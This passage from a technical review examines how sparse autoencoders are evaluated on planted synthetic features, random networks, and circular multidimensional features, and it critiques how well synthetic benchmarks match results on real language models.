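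An obvious next step is to train the same baselines on planted data. In this many dimensions, a soft-frozen latent could reach a cosine of at most about 0.67 with a typical feature, so none should pass a threshold of 0.8. If an indirect score were the same for the soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs, it would fail to detect a known loss of recovery.

### Planted data through a random network

An SAE may also score well because it has found real sparse structure that did not come from the model's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues explored this with planted data in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They generated vectors as Conjecture had, passed them through a two-layer network with random weights, and trained L1 SAEs on the network's inputs and on its outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean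 and standard deviation.

SAEs trained on the network's inputs recovered the planted features almost perfectly at suitable penalties. They also needed much less activity to reconstruct the planted data than to reconstruct the noise. This difference nearly disappeared for SAEs trained on the network's outputs, which could reconstruct those outputs fairly sparsely whether or not the inputs contained planted features.

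Part of this follows from the equations. A linear layer $W$ turns $\sum_i c_i d_i$ into $\sum_i c_i (W d_i)$, so the sparse features survive with new directions. A two-layer ReLU network can also add structure of its own, because its output is

$$\sum_j h_j v_j,$$

where $h_j \geq 0$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ is that unit's column of output weights. This has the same form as the linear model, with a dictionary that nobody planted or trained. For zero-mean noise and no biases, each unit is silent only half the time, which is not very sparse, so this may be a small part of the explanation. Heap and colleagues could not compute MMCS on the outputs, having no known directions to compare with. Scoring the latents against both the $W d_i$ and the $v_j$ would be a simple way to see which structure the SAE picked up.

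The same thing happens in language models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. The two sets of SAEs often got similar automated interpretation scores, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The SAEs did differ in how many different tokens activated each latent: in later layers, latents from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. So SAEs may well learn more from a trained model, but average interpretability scores don't reveal the difference.

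### What the generators assume

All the planted tests so far assume that each feature has one fixed direction and that features add together without changing one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns". An experimenter can correct a bad guess about firing rates or correlations by changing a setting, but if features do not have single directions, the scores are no longer meaningful.

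There is good evidence that some language model features are not one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as irreducibly multidimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

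Two latents are enough to span a circle's plane, but then both usually have to fire. A sparsity penalty favours many latents around the circle, with only one or two active at a time. Suppose an SAE learns seven latents, one for each day, evenly spaced around a planted circle. How well it scores depends on how the experimenter writes down the planted feature:

| Planted directions listed | MMCS, planted to learned | MMCS, learned to planted | Uniqueness |
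|---|---|---|---|
| The seven days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular axes, one through a day | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

With absolute cosines, the 0.45 becomes 0.90. F1 has no clear meaning for the axes either, since a position on the circle is not a feature that switches on and off. A better test would follow Engels and colleagues, who found the circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and looking at what each group reconstructed alone. With a planted circle, the experimenter can check whether one group spans the right plane and reproduces the right positions.

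Curved features could also use up the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. They treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature, so as to minimise

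$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's firing rate and $L_i$ its loss. Suppose a circle appears in 20 per cent of vectors and its loss is $n^{-0.5}$, while an ordinary feature appears in 0.1 per cent and costs 1 until it gets a latent. Ignoring the sparsity cost, the circle receives about 22 latents before the rare feature receives its first. For a feature that appears in 0.001 per cent of vectors, the figure is about 460.

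Suppose firing rates fall with feature rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each curved feature falls with the number of latents $n$ assigned to it as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the SAE grows. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing up the shape and the loss levelled off early. They leave open which case describes real models. In either case, matching the number of latents to the number of planted features is no longer an obvious choice of width.

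### How much shared patterns prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark is realistic enough because it reproduces five patterns seen in language models:

1. Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality scores despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised classifiers.
4. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
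5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

They conclude that results on the benchmark carry over to real SAEs. But the ranking of architectures barely changed in most of their ablations, so it can't be used to determine which of those settings is right.

Several of the patterns would likely appear on almost any data. Detectors that fire more often generally catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. Classifiers trained on labels have an advantage over SAEs trained without them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both end up applying thresholds to a linear encoder's output, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU to do well on synthetic data.

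The first two patterns are more informative, because an unrealistic generator could easily have ranked the architectures differently. But the language-model results come from SAEBench, which includes SCR and TPP, and the synthetic results depend on the training recipe, as the reversal in the previous section showed. TopK's lead on the planted data of Korznikov and colleagues also did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one.

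A sharper test would compare how SAEs train on synthetic models built under different hypotheses about what features are, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest. For example, one could replace some of the benchmark's fixed directions with circles and check whether the five patterns still appear. If they do, the patterns are not evidence that features are fixed directions. The cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour should be more informative, because Michaud and colleagues expect it to be close to 1 where many latents represent the same curved feature.
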